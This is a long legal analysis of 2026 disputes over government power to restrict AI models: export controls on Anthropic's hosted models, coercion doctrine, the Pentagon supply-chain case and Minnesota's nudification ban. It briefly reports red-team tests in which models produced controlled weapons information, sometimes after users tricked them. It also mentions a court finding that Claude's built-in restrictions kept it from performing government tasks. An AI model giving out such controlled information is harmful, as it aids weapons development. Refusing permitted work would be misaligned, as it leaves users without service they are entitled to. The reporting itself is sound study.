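BIS itself had taken this view of cloud computing in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if the users receive no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. They do not bind a court, and an agency may change its position. But under *Loper Bright*, judges decide what the statute means, and BIS's consistent past practice favors Anthropic's customers.

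The government's best reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access then gradually turns into something like possession. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review answers that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make model access a controlled release.

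The comparison holds only for foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion appears only in the deemed-export rule. Sending a copy of controlled object code abroad can still be an export. Distillation also produces a different model with some of the original's abilities, so the rival does not obtain the item that Lutnick's letter covered. And the risk comes from a few customers who send enormous numbers of queries, which could justify limits on their accounts but hardly a ban on a Canadian lawyer who sends ten queries a day.

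Comparing weights to object code helps officials somewhat under the First Amendment, but it could hurt them here by placing the weights outside the deemed-export rule when a foreign employee in San Francisco handles them. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both treat weights as technology, which keeps them within the rule. Theirs is probably the better reading, since anyone with the weights and the architecture has the whole working model.

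The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending on June 30. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS does not yet have this power. The inference is fair but not decisive, because legislators sometimes propose a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. The bill also would not settle which items are controlled, since it covers remote access only to items that the regulations already control.

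### Rozenshtein's theory of outputs

Rozenshtein suggests a different argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. If a model explains how to build or operate a controlled cyberattack tool, the explanation may itself be technology. It would then not matter whether the customer received the model, because the customer received the explanation through the chat, which is a written exchange.

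Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* had argued for this reading in more detail. The rules control information according to what it is for, and a missile schematic poses the same risk whether an engineer or a model drew it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers on weapons technology that the State Department controls under a separate set of rules. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, though nobody checked the answers' accuracy by building anything from them. The article concludes that the company running a model is the exporter, even when a user tricks the model into answering.

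The regulations exclude published information, and a company could argue that this covers much of what models write because it is already public. But Just Security points out that a model can combine scattered facts into something no one has published, much as Judge Warren thought Howard Morland had done with the hydrogen bomb. Answering one customer is also not publication. Harvard Law Review suggests that the regulations might not reach Anthropic because its software was widely disseminated, but this gives too much weight to how many people could use Fable, since none could download it and pass it on.

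The outputs theory is the government's strongest argument about hosted models, but it does not fit Lutnick's order well. He required a license for the models, did not mention particular answers and, according to Mayer Brown, did not identify any controlled item that the models help to make or use. Most of the conversations he stopped had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban could be defended only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not block dangerous answers, which was the fact in dispute. If the theory justifies a license for Fable, it also justifies one for every model that can produce controlled information. The Law Reform Institute's tests suggest that this would include the leading models of several companies.

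| What a foreign person receives | Inside the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Probably a deemed export, if the weights are controlled technology | An export, if the weights are a controlled item |
| The ability to send prompts | Probably not an export | Probably not an export, on BIS's own cloud opinions |
| An answer containing controlled technical information | Probably a deemed export | Probably an export |

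BIS had more orthodox tools, such as a temporary holding category on the control list, which Mayer Brown mentions. BIS could use it to publish the technical features that make a model worrying, so every developer would know the threshold. That would have answered the complaint that Lutnick singled out one company, but it would not have made remote access an export.

### Emergency powers and the Berman Amendment

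The president has broader authority under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. IEEPA can also restrict services, which the export regulations mostly do not. The Treasury Department already uses it to stop Americans from supplying certain cloud-based services to Russia. But Lutnick did not invoke IEEPA, and according to Harvard Law Review, it would have been an even weaker basis for the order. An existing emergency order on information technology, for example, concerns threats from foreign adversaries and mainly targets imports.

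IEEPA also contains the Berman Amendment, which denies the president power to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", trade in information or informational materials. Congress wanted books, films and news to cross borders even when other trade could not. The statute protects materials such as publications, photographs and artworks in any format.

Judges applied these limits to apps in two disputes from 2020, after President Trump used IEEPA that summer against TikTok and WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), WeChat users sued, and Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, blocked the WeChat restrictions on First Amendment grounds the day before they were to begin. She reasoned that many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for WeChat, and that the government had milder options, such as keeping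 the app off official devices.

The TikTok rulings were based on the Berman Amendment. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., blocked a ban on new downloads in September and the remaining restrictions in December. He reasoned that TikTok carries videos, art and news, and that shutting it down would at least indirectly restrict their exchange. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), a judge in Pennsylvania sided with three TikTok creators on similar grounds. All of these rulings were preliminary, and the Biden administration revoked the underlying orders in 2021 before an appeals court decided the merits.

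A lawyer for Anthropic's customers could say that a chatbot delivers text as TikTok delivers videos, so cutting off the chatbot indirectly restricts informational materials. That argument is plausible for essays and legal research but weaker for working attack code, which a customer wants for what it does. The comparison with TikTok is also imperfect because the Treasury's sanctions rules protect materials that already exist. Most TikTok videos exist before anyone watches them, but a chatbot writes its answer on request, which looks more like a custom service. Nichols did not have to consider that difference. The amendment also has an exception for some materials that older export-control provisions restricted on national security grounds, and Commerce could argue that the exception carries over to the 2018 Act.

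Section 4817, Lutnick's second ground, bars the Secretary from applying its controls to technology described in the part of IEEPA that contains the Berman Amendment. If Fable's answers are informational materials, a customer could therefore use the amendment against the interim controls, even though Lutnick never relied on IEEPA. The amendment would not directly defeat his reliance on section 744.22. Harvard Law Review is therefore only partly right to describe the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack.

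In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA. Rasser calls the major questions doctrine central to that decision. The ruling has no direct effect on the June order, which rested on a different statute. It also would not necessarily invalidate a future order under IEEPA. The Act expressly lets a president prohibit exports, and a ban on foreign access is closer to that wording than a tariff is.

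A challenger would use it mainly by analogy. If "export" includes answering a prompt, BIS could demand licenses for much of the American cloud industry, and a judge might expect Congress to have clearly authorized that. Government lawyers would answer that Lutnick restricted two products of one company for less than three weeks, which is far less than reorganizing the power grid or taxing the country's imports. They would add that presidents traditionally have more latitude in foreign affairs. The challenger has the stronger argument if the court considers the legal theory, but the government does if the court considers only what the order did.

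### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

The one known court challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California. Its drafting and case-management software for lawyers is built on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 the company sued the federal government in the trial court where Nichols had heard the TikTok case. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order freezing enforcement. Anthropic did not join the case.

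Legion argued that no statute authorized the order, that the Berman Amendment protected the models' outputs, and that regulating AI in this way was a major question for Congress. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because competitors would pull ahead while it waited.

A customer can challenge an order addressed to its supplier if the order caused it a concrete injury that a ruling would probably cure. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. The order targeted Legion's Canadian developers directly. It also left Anthropic no practical way to serve Legion's American staff, though the government might have argued that they lost access because Anthropic decided to switch the models off for everyone. Anthropic was saying publicly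 that it wanted to restore access, so a ruling against the government would very likely have helped Legion. The WeChat case is a useful precedent because users won that injunction without the company as a party.

The 2018 Act was a harder obstacle for Legion. People who challenge a federal agency usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions, but the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's export-control functions from that statute's provisions on court review. A challenger must instead rely on the Constitution or show that the department acted entirely outside its powers, which is much harder than showing that it misread a regulation. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared claims that an agency exceeded its powers in this way to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. Legion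 could therefore have lost even if its reading of "release" was the better one.

The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and public reports of the case cover only its filing. Judges normally dismiss a request to cancel an order that no longer exists. They make an exception when a defendant voluntarily stops the challenged conduct but could easily resume it, or when a dispute is likely to recur but always ends too soon for a ruling, as with the expired press order in *Nebraska Press*. Legion could point out that Lutnick had claimed the right to readjust the controls if circumstances changed. The government would answer that he later withdrew them completely, that they concerned a flaw Anthropic had since addressed, and that nothing suggested Legion would lose access again.

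No court has therefore decided whether hosted access to a model is an export, whether the Berman Amendment covers a chatbot's answers, whether an "is informed" letter can apply to every foreigner, or whether Lutnick's order was a prior restraint. BIS could still send the same kind of letter to another developer, which would again have to choose within hours between switching off its model and risking prosecution on an untested reading of the rules.

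## When does government pressure on an AI company count as an unlawful order?

Officials may ask an AI company to delay a model, add filters or limit its customers, and the company may agree. But officials violate the First Amendment if they threaten the company with government punishment in order to suppress speech. No judge reviewed the private talks that shaped the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led to conflicting rulings from two courts.

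### Persuasion and coercion

In the 1950s, Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from objectionable reading. It could not ban books or fine anyone. It sent book distributors lists of titles it disliked, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. A police officer usually visited one distributor soon after each notice to ask what he had done about it, and the distributor stopped selling the listed books.

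In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated the commission's notices as an informal prior restraint, rejecting the state's argument that the commission only gave advice. Justice William Brennan reasoned that people do not lightly ignore veiled threats of prosecution. He also objected that no judge reviewed the notices and that the publishers had no chance to defend their books. The publishers could sue even though the commission had put pressure only on the distributor.

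*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a more powerful official, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had privately offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to proceed. A plaintiff must describe conduct that, in context, a reasonable person could understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Vullo could criticize the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use that enforcement to punish or suppress the group's advocacy.

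Government pressure violates this rule only if officials make a threat and intend it to suppress speech. A regulator who threatens a carmaker over faulty brakes does not violate the First Amendment, so a developer under pressure would again have to show that its model's release or outputs are speech.

### Why users struggle to sue

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued officials who had urged platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election, and won an injunction in the lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It did not decide whether anyone had coerced the platforms. To get an injunction, a user had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict that user's posts because of an official's actions. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such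 posts and had begun doing so before many of the requests, so the users could rarely trace a deletion to the government.

The users also claimed a right to hear other people whose posts had disappeared. The Court found this theory too broad and required a concrete, specific connection between listener and speaker.

A paying customer of a chatbot has a closer connection to it than a reader has to strangers' posts. But tracing a refusal to the government is much harder, because developers have their own commercial and ethical reasons to train models to refuse some requests, and a user usually cannot tell who wanted the model to refuse.

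### The pressure of June 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for the government to review models before release. Semafor called the reviews "nominally voluntary". On its own, an invitation to submit a model for testing is persuasion, because a company loses nothing by declining. But ten days later the Commerce Department bypassed that process and used export controls against Anthropic, and Fable 5 went offline. After that, other developers had reason to treat an invitation as a warning. In a lawsuit, though, a court would look for something officials said or did to convey a threat, and a developer's fear alone would not be enough.

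OpenAI accepted the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners and launched it on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. That suggests OpenAI was reluctant, but a company can agree reluctantly without being coerced. The government had just shown what it could do to a developer, which supports a claim of coercion, but there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with the same treatment. A judge would want to know what the White House said in private.

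The argument that the government coerced Anthropic is stronger for Fable 5's new filters, because the government was already imposing a penalty while the parties negotiated. SpeechMap reports that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, and that Commerce reviewed the filters' thresholds. Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. If Lutnick lacked authority to require a license, as seems likely for hosted access, he was bargaining with a power he did not have. The order would then be unlawful, but that alone would not prove that he meant to suppress speech.

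SpeechMap, a project that measures what AI models refuse to discuss, considers the result a licensing scheme that nobody can review. Commerce published no standard and no account of its demands. SpeechMap argues that Anthropic can no longer loosen its cybersecurity filters because it has seen what happens when officials find them inadequate. The government's role in the biology filters is even less clear. Officials may have demanded nothing, been satisfied with the existing filters, or made demands that those filters already met. The public record is consistent with all three, so a user whose biology question is refused has nobody obvious to sue.

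A government lawyer would describe the same events as lawful cooperation on security. Officials tested a product, reported a flaw and lifted the restrictions when the company fixed it. The filters target code for breaking into computers, and even SpeechMap accepts that nobody set out to restrict speech. The limits on GPT-5.6 ended within weeks, and a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance. Anthropic had also sued the same administration in March and won an injunction, so it was probably not too frightened to go to court.

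SpeechMap's complaint about secrecy is convincing, but "unreviewable" goes too far, because the companies could have sued. A security researcher whose routine debugging request now goes to a weaker model also has better evidence than the users in *Murthy* had, because Lutnick publicly took credit for approving the model. The researcher would still have to show that Anthropic would relax the filter if the government lost. That is uncertain, since Anthropic had cybersecurity filters before Commerce intervened and may want to keep the new ones. In SpeechMap's own early tests, answers changed for only a small fraction of prompts.

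### A penalty that reached court

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying Claude was not safe enough for either purpose. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide services. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

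The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In a letter dated March 3, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. The public could still use Claude, but Anthropic estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

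Anthropic sued on March 9. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked all three measures on March 26 in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She left the Department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and the appeal was later put on hold at both sides' request.

Lin reached her full decision on August 27, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A judge may grant summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial, when the important facts are not in dispute.

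| Anthropic's claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Officials retaliated against its speech | Anthropic won, except against four bodies that took no part |
| Officials gave it no notice or hearing before the penalty | Anthropic won, with the same exception |
| Hegseth's actions broke the procurement statute and were arbitrary | Anthropic won |
| Agencies imposed sanctions without legal authority | Anthropic won against nine agencies; the government won for the four uninvolved bodies and for five agencies that had taken only interim steps |
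| The president exceeded his constitutional powers | The government won |

To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government must then show that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Officials argued that they had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. But Lin cited Hegseth's announcement, in which he attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Department's risk memo, whose author complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The usage limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a security risk. The day after the designation, the memo's author told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

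Courts apply a more lenient test when the government responds to speech as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this test did not apply, because barring defense contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went far beyond choosing a supplier, and that the government would have lost under it anyway. She also relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business terms cannot involve protected speech.

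The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. Anthropic had lost its right to compete for federal work and had suffered a public attack on its reputation. Officials can act without notice in an emergency, such as when a warning would lead a suspected terrorist group to move its money, but Lin found no such emergency here. The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access models already running on the Department's systems. Anthropic could have corrected this mistake if officials had asked.

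Hegseth's letter cited a 2010 procurement law, section 3252 of title 10, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The law also requires the secretary to determine that milder measures are not reasonably available, but the record contained only an unsupported statement that they were not. The wrong official wrote the risk assessment, and he finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

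Anthropic lost the claim about presidential power because it had cited several contracting laws only in passing. Breaking a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had not shown the president lacked any constitutional authority for his order. Lin entered final judgment and vacated the designation, according to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker.

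Joel Thayer, who also filed a brief for the government in a parallel case, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). That uncertainty is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin allowed, but it does not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for unrelated work.

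### The conflicting ruling in Washington

Hegseth had sent a second letter, which imposed an exclusion under a 2018 law, section 4713 of title 41. Challenges to such exclusions go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend this one. The court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with having judges manage military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

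On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had ample support for seeing a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and a dispute over an overseas military operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Katsas also held that prompt notice after the exclusion, with a fair chance to contest it, satisfied due process.

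Differences between the two statutes explain part of the disagreement. The 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary, and it allows officials to delay notice when national security urgently requires action. The rulings conflict more directly over motive. Katsas found that the Department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. But Lin had relied mainly on different speech, the company's public criticism of the Department's demands.

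Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At oral argument she had said she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", Law & Crime reported. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's words supported the opposite reading. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

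Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law, despite its victory in California.

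### If the government acts on safety evidence

Neither court decided whether Claude's outputs are speech or whether the government may take a dangerous model offline. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's public statements about AI, not the model. A developer could use her ruling against a halt only if officials were punishing it for its statements or if officials had skipped legally required steps.

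The June order shows how the two sides might argue about motive. Anthropic could have cited the February announcements as evidence that officials were still punishing it. The government would have pointed to the newly reported bypass and to the talks about cooperation it had held with Anthropic since April. Under Lin's approach, officials would have to prove that they would have issued the order without any wish to retaliate, not merely that they could have. The best evidence would be how they treated other developers. If rival models could find the same software flaws, as Anthropic said, officials would need a good explanation for restricting only Anthropic's.

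Officials would also need a better record than Hegseth's, which consisted mainly of a four-page memo written after two of the three measures. To order a halt, they should have test results before they act, identify the dangerous ability, and explain why a new filter or a shorter list of customers would not be enough. The developer should see the unclassified evidence, partly because it may know that the tests are wrong.

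How soon the government must show a company its evidence depends on the urgency. If attackers are already using a model to break into hospitals, officials have a strong reason to suspend it first and hold a hearing within days. Their reason is much weaker if the flaw is minor or the model has not been released. Lin would probably have required a specific reason for the 90-minute deadline in June. Katsas's opinion suggests that prompt notice afterwards can be enough, at least where a statute allows it.

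Both courts accepted that judges owe officials some deference on national security. Lin quoted the Supreme Court's warning that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role" and refused to defer to a fear that the evidence contradicted. The Washington ruling is more favorable to the government, but it concerned what the military buys for itself. An order that takes a model away from private customers would not be a purchasing decision, so the government would have to defend it as regulation.

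## Can the government ban a category of AI outputs?

The government can ban a category of AI outputs, such as fake nude photographs or instructions for making a weapon, with little justification if everything in it is unprotected speech. If the ban also covers protected speech, the government usually has to satisfy strict scrutiny. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" is the main American test so far, and it is on hold while a federal appeals court considers it.

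If outputs are speech, a judge asks whether the ban falls within a recognized category of unprotected speech, how far it reaches beyond that category, and whether a narrower rule would work equally well. A company can argue that the ban is unlawful as applied to its own conduct. It can also bring a facial challenge, which seeks to strike down the whole law because it has too many unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. The Supreme Court stressed in *Moody* that facial challenges are hard to win.

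### Virtual images and age checks

In 1996 Congress banned sexual images that merely appear to show children, including images made entirely by computer. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Photographs of real abuse are unprotected because a child suffers when someone makes them and again as they circulate, but a wholly invented image has no such victim. The government argued that abusers would show virtual images to children to seduce them, that the images encourage abuse, and that prosecutors could not tell them from real ones. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

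The Court did not review a separate provision on morphed images, which alter a picture of a real child, and it noted that these do harm real children. In 2014, the Eighth Circuit, which now has xAI's appeal, upheld the conviction of a defendant who had put a girl's face on a picture of two adults having sex. The court applied strict scrutiny instead of declaring the picture unprotected, and the government still won. Justice Clarence Thomas, concurring in *Ashcroft*, left room for a broader ban if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute people for real images. Realistic AI images make that argument more plausible than it was in 2002, but no majority of the Court has adopted it.

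In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Texas age-check case, the Court explained when a milder test applies. Some sexual material is obscene for minors but not for adults, so a state may keep it from minors. Requiring proof of age is an ordinary way to enforce that limit, and the burden on adults is incidental because they can still see the material after proving their age. By the same reasoning, a state could probably require adults to prove their age before a chatbot writes erotica for them. *Paxton* would not help a state defend a law forbidding chatbots to write erotica for anyone, because that law would be an outright ban.

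### What Minnesota banned

The ban, enacted as the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They may not let a user "nudify" an image or do it for the user, and nobody may advertise a service that does so. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The definition covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe the intimate part belongs to that person. Tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user are exempt.

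The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. People depicted in the images can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and an injunction.

A trial judge denied xAI emergency relief without deciding whether Minnesota's nudification law was constitutional, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it reveals little about how the judges see the merits.

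### xAI's objections and the state's answers

xAI says it already forbids users to nudify real people, and it has sued some who did. Its complaint is that the law covers much more than abuse. The definition of "intimate part" comes from Minnesota's criminal sexual conduct code and includes the buttocks, the breast and the inner thigh. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) quotes the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson, who points out that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini. Consent is no defense, because the law never mentions it. xAI adds shirtless men, medical and religious illustrations, political parody and images that nobody ever shares.

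The Minnesota Legislature could have avoided some of this. An early Senate draft, *Prohibition on Nudification Technology*, borrowed its definition from the state's existing law on sexual deepfakes, which covers roughly the genitals, the anus and women's nipples. The legislature switched to the broader definition in the next draft.

The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) presents strong evidence of harm. Three women told legislators that a man they knew and trusted had made fake pornography of them. One said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. Another missed two months of work and went into debt. RAINN, an anti-sexual violence organization, reported that more than 24 million people had used nudification apps in a single month. The memorandum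 also notes that xAI concedes the state's interest is compelling.

The main dispute is over how well the ban fits the problem. xAI says existing laws already deal with it, including Minnesota's deepfake statute and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers the publication of nonconsensual intimate images. The state replies that those laws come too late, because someone must first find the image and identify whoever made it. More than half of victims do not know who that was. The Minnesota Attorney General compares relying on these laws to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak. He also argues that a victim loses her dignity and privacy as soon as the tool makes the image, even if only the user sees it.

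That is a good reason to regulate the tool, but it does not settle which test applies. The state argues for intermediate scrutiny, relying on *Corley* to say that it is regulating what Grok's image generator can do, not what anyone expresses. The comparison is weak because the program in *Corley* unlocked films regardless of what they showed, whereas nobody can tell whether a service has nudified someone without looking at what the picture shows.

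The state also points out that people may still make the same picture with an editing program that takes skill to use, which suggests that the state is targeting a technology and not a message. But a skilled forger can humiliate a victim just as badly, so the law doesn't address some of the harm when it exempts these programs. The state's best explanation for the exemption is scale, because an automatic tool lets a 12-year-old do in seconds what once took expertise.

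### The earlier ruling on private images

Minnesota's highest court had already upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state prosecuted Michael Casillas under that law after he used his former girlfriend's login to take a sexual video of her from her online storage, sent it to 44 people and posted it online.

In *State v. Casillas*, the state asked the court to treat serious invasions of privacy as a new category of unprotected speech, and the court refused. Justice Natalie Hudson wrote for the court that the law covered some protected speech, because a nude photo of an adult is not necessarily obscene (Hudson 2020). The court still upheld the law because it satisfied even strict scrutiny. The nudification ban lacks most of the features that made that law narrow.

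| Feature | Private-images law | Nudification ban |
|---|---|---|
| Images covered | Sexual acts or exposed intimate parts, in images the subject could expect to stay private | Any realistic added "intimate part", including an inner thigh |
| Forbidden act | Sharing the image | Letting a tool create it, even if nobody shares it |
| Consent | No offense if the person agreed | Irrelevant |
| State of mind | The sharer must act intentionally | None required |
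| Exemptions | Seven, including medical treatment, education and matters of public interest | Tools that require skill |

Hudson was also reassured that 46 other states had passed similar laws, but Minnesota's nudification ban is the first of its kind.

*Casillas* held that many nonconsensual sexual images are protected, but that the state had justified restricting them. The state misreads the case in citing it to show that such images are unprotected. xAI's supporters can also rely too heavily on the ruling. The court did not declare every feature of the old law essential, and a federal court need not follow a state court's reading of the First Amendment.

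The ban's lack of a consent exception is hard to defend under strict scrutiny. The state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is a fair answer under intermediate scrutiny, where it matters that people have other ways to express themselves. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to show that a ban with a consent exception would be less effective. It might be able to show this for pictures of other people, since software cannot easily check whether the person in a photo consented and an abuser would lie. RAINN mentions a study in which fewer than half of nudification apps asked about consent. But the argument is much weaker for a service that can verify that users are editing pictures of themselves, and it does not explain why the ban covers the inner thigh.

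On parody, the state argues that the law exempts anything a reasonable person would not take as fact, but the exemption in the text is narrower. The viewer only has to believe that the body part belongs to the person. A photorealistic picture of a flabby politician boxing shirtless could therefore break the law even if everyone knows the fight never happened.

The state's best hope may be that xAI brought a facial challenge, which attacks the law as a whole. The Minnesota Attorney General points out that xAI reported suspending 50,000 accounts in 2026 and alerting the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children more than 70,000 times, but offered no comparable figures for lawful images that the law would block. A court could therefore leave the law in place and rule on the bikini pictures case by case. But if it applies strict scrutiny to the whole law, the ban will probably fail as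 written.

In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the U.S. Justice Department took no side on the injunction but objected that the law goes further than federal law. *Judge To xAI* (Techdirt, 2026) reports that the ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the law but said the final one did not strike the right balance between free speech and remedies for victims.

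A narrower law could keep most of the benefit. It could cover only realistic images of genitals, bare breasts or sexual acts, made without the subject's consent, and punish companies that know, or recklessly ignore, that their service produces them. It could also exempt medical and newsworthy images and protect companies that take effective precautions.

### Election deepfakes and Section 230

Bans on deceptive election content are harder to defend than nudification laws, which protect people from a recognizable private injury, because they restrict political speech. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged two California laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. One barred people from distributing certain deceptive election material around the time of a vote. The other required large platforms to remove or label such material, and X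 Corp., Musk's social media company, joined the challenge to it.

Judge John Mendez, a federal trial judge in Sacramento, ruled against both laws in August 2025. He struck down the ban on distribution under the First Amendment. He had earlier found that the state had less restrictive options, such as letting people answer false speech with more speech. He ruled against the platform law under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that prevents states from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. He therefore did not need to decide whether the platform law also violated the First Amendment.

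Section 230 is much less useful to a company whose own model makes the material. It protects a service only for content from others, and anyone who helps create or develop content counts as a provider of it. A site that hosts a fake video made elsewhere can invoke Section 230, but a company whose model generates a video from a one-line request probably cannot. The nudification law expressly preserves any protection Section 230 gives, which could help an app store accused of offering someone else's nudification app more than it helps xAI.

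No court has ruled on the merits of Minnesota's election deepfake law. Kohls and a state legislator asked a federal judge to block it and lost in January 2025. The judge found that the law did not cover Kohls's labeled parodies and that the legislator had waited too long. The Eighth Circuit affirmed in 2026. X Corp. challenged the law separately in *X Corp. v. Ellison*, under both the First Amendment and Section 230. The state has asked the judge to dismiss that case, arguing that X has not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

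### Dangerous instructions

Two categories of unprotected speech, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct, seem to apply when a model explains how to make weapons, but neither fits well when the model is answering a stranger. People who want to stop models from giving such explanations often assume that they are already unprotected.

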